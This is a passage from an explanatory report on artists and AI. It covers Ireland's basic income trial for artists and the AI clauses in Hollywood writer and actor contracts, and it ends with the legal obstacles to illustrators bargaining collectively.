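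After a year, the recipients' work outside the arts had fallen from 8.4 to 6.4 hours a week, while the control group's had risen from 9.6 to 10.3. The estimated effect of the payment, based on the difference between these two changes (difference-in-differences), was 2.7 fewer hours a week.

The table combines their results with the two-year results in Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025).

| Effect compared with the control group | After one year | After two years |
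|---|---|---|
| Time on creative practice | +8 hours a week | +11 hours a week |
| Felt downhearted or depressed | −6 percentage points | −15 percentage points |
| Experienced anxiety | −8 percentage points | −16 percentage points |
| Spending on creative practice | +€550 a month | +€250 a month |
| Price of commissions | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The government assigned the payment at random and almost everyone stayed in the trial, so this is much stronger evidence than any of the surveys of creatives. The main weakness is that participants reported their own feelings and hours. They knew which group they were in, and recipients had a reason to give answers that would help the scheme continue.

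In October 2024, 54% of recipients had recently felt downhearted or depressed despite the money, compared with 75% of the control group. The control group's figure had been about 74% a year earlier, so it hardly changed while AI tools were spreading. This is only weak evidence that AI didn't cause a sudden rise in depression, because the tools were still limited and the rate was already more than twice that of the general population.

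The payment also kept people working in the arts. The share of the control group who had done no arts work in the previous six months rose from 6% to 13.5% in two years, while among recipients it stayed between 4% and 5.5%. A secure income made it easier to try things that might not succeed. In the first year, recipients spent over two hours more a week on research and experimentation, but only half an hour more on training.

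Recipients of the basic income did not end up with noticeably higher commission fees, even though a guaranteed income should make it easier to turn down a bad offer. This matters for artists whose fees are falling because of AI. The payment also made no difference to how likely recipients were to work unpaid, according to gov.ie's *Basic Income for the Arts*, the press release for the two-year report.

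Sanders and Piggott (2026), in *What happens when you give artists free money?*, calculate that recipients of the Irish payment earned €500 a month more from the arts, earned €280 less from other work and received €100 less in benefits. This left them about €120 a month better off, even without counting the payment. A similar programme in New York paid 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months. According to *Testing the empirical validity of the work preference labor supply model* (2026), it also led to more arts work, but earnings fell both inside and outside the arts. That study matched participants with similar artists instead of assigning the money at random, so the Irish result is more reliable.

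The Irish government claims that its Basic Income for the Arts pilot returned €1.39 to society for every €1 spent, but that figure depends heavily on how economists value wellbeing. According to gov.ie's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*, better psychological wellbeing accounted for almost €80 million of the benefits, against a net cost of about €72 million. Without the wellbeing benefits, the return would be about 28 cents per €1.

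### The scheme that followed

In October 2025 the government announced that the programme would become permanent. The new scheme also pays €325 a week to 2,000 people chosen at random, but only for three years, after which another 2,000 replace them. Baker (2026), in *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts*, writes that more than 10,000 people applied, so fewer than one in five could get a place.

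The scheme started slowly. Applications closed in May 2026, but only 780 people had heard by mid-October that they were eligible, and another 450 heard in November (Loughlin, *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a ‘shambles’*, 2026). By early December the government had selected 1,247 recipients and rejected 150 of 166 appeals. The government won't fill the remaining places until it has decided the other 16 appeals, and some artists will have to wait until the new year (The Irish Times, *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding*, 2026).

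Baker, who writes for a network that campaigns for a universal basic income, objects that the permanent scheme is just as temporary for each artist as the trial was. This limits how much it can help someone plan a career. Three years of payments come to about €50,700 before tax. That is enough to get an artist through a failed course like the illustrator's, but the payments stop two years before a successful course would have paid for itself.

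## The AI clauses in Hollywood contracts

American film and television unions have tried to set the terms on which employers may use AI. The Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, and SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors and other performers, won their first AI clauses for film and television in 2023, after strikes that lasted months. Both bargained with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which negotiates for the studios and streaming services. ChatGPT had come out only months before the talks, and neither side knew which tasks AI would do next. Written By, the Writers Guild's magazine, recalls that writers watched ChatGPT's release with "grim anticipation".

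### What the writers won in 2023

In the contract text published by the Writers Guild of America (2023), the companies agree that AI is not a person and so can't be a "writer". The text it generates therefore isn't "literary material", the contract's term for what writers are paid and credited for.

If a company gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells her to base her script on it, the company must disclose that AI generated it. The company can't pay her less because of the text, and the text doesn't count as source material when the guild decides the credits. She also doesn't lose her "separated rights", which writers of original scripts keep and which include payments for sequels.

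A company can't require a writer to use ChatGPT or similar software as a condition of employment. She may use it if the company agrees, and the result then counts as her own writing.

According to the Writers Guild of America's *Artificial Intelligence*, companies must disclose any AI-generated material they give a writer, but the contract clause is narrower and covers only material the writer is told to use as a basis for her work. An executive who describes the plot of an AI-generated draft in a meeting hasn't given her any written material, so the clause wouldn't require disclosure.

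### A studio draft and a hired writer

Suppose a studio generates a complete screenplay for a film costing at least $5 million, then hires a writer to revise it before May 2027. The fees below are minimums from the Writers Guild of America's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026). The first column shows what the studio could argue if the clause didn't exist.

| | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
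| Writer's minimum fee | $46,152 | $126,899 |
| Generated draft, when deciding credit | Source material | Doesn't count |
| Separated rights | Could be lost | Draft can't disqualify her |

The clause raises the studio's minimum payment by $80,747, from $46,152 for a rewrite to $126,899 for an original screenplay. The higher figure consists of $103,822 for the screenplay and $23,077 because the writer started with no assigned material. The increase is a little smaller if the writer's contract calls the job a "page-one rewrite", a category added in 2026 for replacing nearly all of an existing script, which pays at least $57,500.

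If the studio then hires a second writer to rewrite the first writer's script, it owes him at least $46,152, and the guild considers her script when it decides his credit. The studio has now spent at least $173,051. That minimum would have been the same without the AI draft, though generating one may have saved some weeks.

The clause covers only text that hasn't been published or exploited. Companies promise not to publish AI text to get around the clause. But if a studio buys the film rights to a self-published novel that the author generated with AI, the novel seems to count as source material like any other. The writer who adapts it would then be owed a minimum of $103,822, without the extra $23,077. This could happen fairly often, because many new ebooks contain AI text.

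### Replicas and synthetic performers

Actors faced a different problem because AI could imitate a particular person. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) defines a digital replica as a copy of someone's voice or likeness made with digital technology. An "employment-based" replica comes from a job on a particular film or series, while an "independently created" one doesn't and may be a replica the actor already had.

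The 2023 contract generally required producers to get an actor's informed consent before using a replica of her, whether employment-based or independently created. For an employment-based replica, the producer also had to pay the actor for the days she would have worked in person. The contract left pay for an independently created replica to negotiation.

The contract did much less about synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying any identifiable actor. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) explains that producers only had to notify the union and bargain over whether they owed anything.

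A critic quoted in Screen Daily's *SAG-AFTRA's Fran Drescher and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland* called the deal a "Faustian bargain" because producers could make consent to AI a condition of being hired. Consent gives little protection to an actor who needs the part. The 2026 contract addresses this only weakly, because producers must now have a business reason for asking to scan someone but don't automatically have to disclose it.

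### The video-game agreement

Video game performers work under a separate SAG-AFTRA contract. They were on strike from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI, and ratified a new agreement in July 2025. It requires companies to get a performer's consent to a digital replica and disclose how they will use it. During a strike, performers can suspend their consent for companies to generate new material.

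In video games, it is hard to define whom a replica copies, because an actor's recorded movements may animate a monster that looks and sounds nothing like her. During the strike, the union complained that the companies' offer left some of these movement performers unprotected. A rule that covers only replicas with a recognisable face or voice would exclude them, even though AI could use their recorded movements to replace them.

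### What the 2026 negotiations changed

The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) keeps the writers' 2023 AI clauses and adds one about training. A company must notify the guild if it is paid to license scripts for training a commercial AI system. If the guild asks, the company must also discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any", but it doesn't have to pay the writers.

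The actors' contract changed more. The table is based on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Residuals are payments for the reuse of a performance.

| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica built from a film's own footage, without a scan | Not explicitly covered | Same protection as other employment-based replicas |
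| Altering a performance without new consent | Allowed within what was "scripted" | Only a script the actor had by the last day she performed the scene |
| Independently created replica | Pay negotiable | At least the day rate, plus residuals where an actor would get them |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts from July 2027 |
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Must also bring "significant additional value" |

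SAG-AFTRA had been expected to ask for a "Tilly tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. The tax would have required a producer using a synthetic performer to pay a union fund what a human actor would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that two studio sources called this a nonstarter, since the studios weren't yet using synthetic performers.

Producers agreed that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds significant value, even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. If they break this commitment, the union can seek damages above what an actor would have earned in the role. If damages were limited to the actor's normal fee, a producer would lose nothing by breaking the commitment, even if the union always found out.

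The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks that both this uncertainty and a process he expects to take about a month will deter producers. This is plausible for a production with a fixed shooting schedule, but an arbitrator could read the phrase generously.

SAG-AFTRA members approved the contract with 91.42% of the vote (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). But *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) puts turnout at about 19%, so only about 17% of eligible members voted for it. Both unions accepted four-year terms instead of the usual three, which is a long time to keep the same rules given how quickly AI agents have improved at freelance projects.

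### Rules about people and rules about techniques

The writers' main rule has remained useful because it doesn't depend on what AI can do. A better model may write a better draft, but it still doesn't count as a writer, and the person who revises the draft still gets the first writer's fee. The Chinese painter P6's rule that she paints faces herself has the same advantage.

The actors' replica rules depended more on how a replica was made. The 2023 definition of an employment-based replica assumed that the actor took part in making it, typically by being scanned. Once producers could build a replica from ordinary footage, they could argue that the definition didn't apply, and the union had to close the gap in 2026.

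The new training clause may become outdated in the same way. It applies only when a company licenses scripts to an unaffiliated business for a "public-facing" AI system, so a studio that trains a model for its own use doesn't have to notify the guild under this clause. The definition of a synthetic performer also excludes one with a human voice, so a generated face voiced by a hired actor seems to fall outside it.

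Contracts can't avoid rules about techniques altogether, because an actor can't give informed consent to every future use of her face and so a contract has to describe particular uses. But comparing synthetic performers with replicas is a clever way to limit the problem. Crabtree-Ireland says there is very little difference in what the two can do. If better models improve both, a synthetic performer won't pass the test just because the technology has advanced.

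### Disputes so far

In the best-known dispute, SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge against a subsidiary of Epic Games in May 2025, after *Fortnite* used AI to generate Darth Vader's voice. The family of James Earl Jones, the late actor who had voiced the character, had agreed to this, but the union objected that the company had replaced performers' work without bargaining over it. The charge relied on general labour law and predated the new video-game agreement, so it didn't test that agreement's clauses.

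No arbitration ruling on the film and television clauses seems to be public. This could mean that companies are complying, that disputes end in private settlements or that writers don't find out when a studio has generated a draft with AI. The clauses on synthetic performers have had little chance to be tested, because studios' use of such performers was still hypothetical during the 2026 talks.

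### Objections to the clauses

The contracts bind only companies that have signed them. The writers' and actors' clauses do not protect a freelancer who draws characters for a small producer's pitch. Unions say they also campaign for laws that would cover everyone. SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026) describes the union's support for the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on unauthorised replicas of people's voices and likenesses. The act could help a non-union voice actor, but not an illustrator whose style a client imitates.

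A more serious weakness is that a minimum fee protects only writers who are hired. If a generated script were good enough to film as it stood, nothing in the AI clauses would oblige the studio to hire anyone. The studio would save $126,899 by hiring nobody, but without the clause it would save only the $46,152 rewrite fee. The clause could therefore give studios a stronger reason to do without writers once AI is good enough. American copyright law gives them a reason to keep using writers, because it doesn't protect a script with no human author, and rivals could copy it.

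Staffing rules protect jobs more directly. Producers of many streaming series must employ at least two writers besides the showrunner during production, whatever software they use. The 2026 contract extends this requirement to more series from January 2027, but it only applies to series that studios choose to order. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026) says that a contraction in the industry has reduced the number of jobs, and American film and television employment has fallen by nearly a third in four years.

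Stricter terms might also send work abroad. The staffing rule applies only when production takes place entirely in the United States or Canada, so a studio can avoid it by filming elsewhere. The AI clauses are a weaker reason to leave, since they add little cost to a production that would use human writers and actors anyway. SAG-AFTRA has responded to the loss of productions by asking for federal tax incentives, which suggests it sees cost as the main problem. There is no clear evidence that the AI clauses have moved any production.

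### Why illustrators can seldom bargain this way

Hollywood unions negotiate with one organisation that represents most large employers, and a strike can stop those employers from making films. Illustrators, by contrast, sell to thousands of publishers, magazines, businesses and self-publishing novelists. If 500 illustrators refused to work for a publisher, it could hire others, license an existing picture or generate one with AI. On a freelance platform, replacements anywhere in the world can bid the same day.

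American law also makes it harder for freelance illustrators to bargain collectively. Federal law gives employees the right to do so and exempts their unions from much of competition law. Studios hire screenwriters as employees, even for a single script, and own the copyright in what they write. A freelance illustrator who keeps her copyright and licenses her pictures can earn extra fees for foreign editions, but the law usually treats her as an independent business rather than an employee.

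If independent illustrators agreed to charge at least £400 or $500 a cover, an American court could treat this as price-fixing. The same would apply if competing American freelancers adopted the informal rule among Bangladeshi freelancers against designing a logo for less than $5. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that a group of self-employed lawyers in Washington had acted illegally by refusing to take court-appointed cases until their fees rose, even though the fees were low and their clients were poor defendants.

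The law isn't completely settled. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that jockeys in Puerto Rico could qualify for the labour exemption even if they were independent contractors, because their dispute was about pay for their labour. An illustrator paid by the hour might use the same argument. An illustrator who sells licences would have a harder time, since a court could decide that she was setting the price of a product.

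The European Union went further in 2022, when the European Commission issued guidelines under which many self-employed people who work alone can bargain collectively, including with online platforms. The guidelines remove much of the legal risk, but illustrators would still need clients with a reason to negotiate.

American illustrators' associations can publish model contracts and advise members to refuse AI training or "derivative use", but each illustrator has to negotiate those terms alone with a client who can hire someone else.
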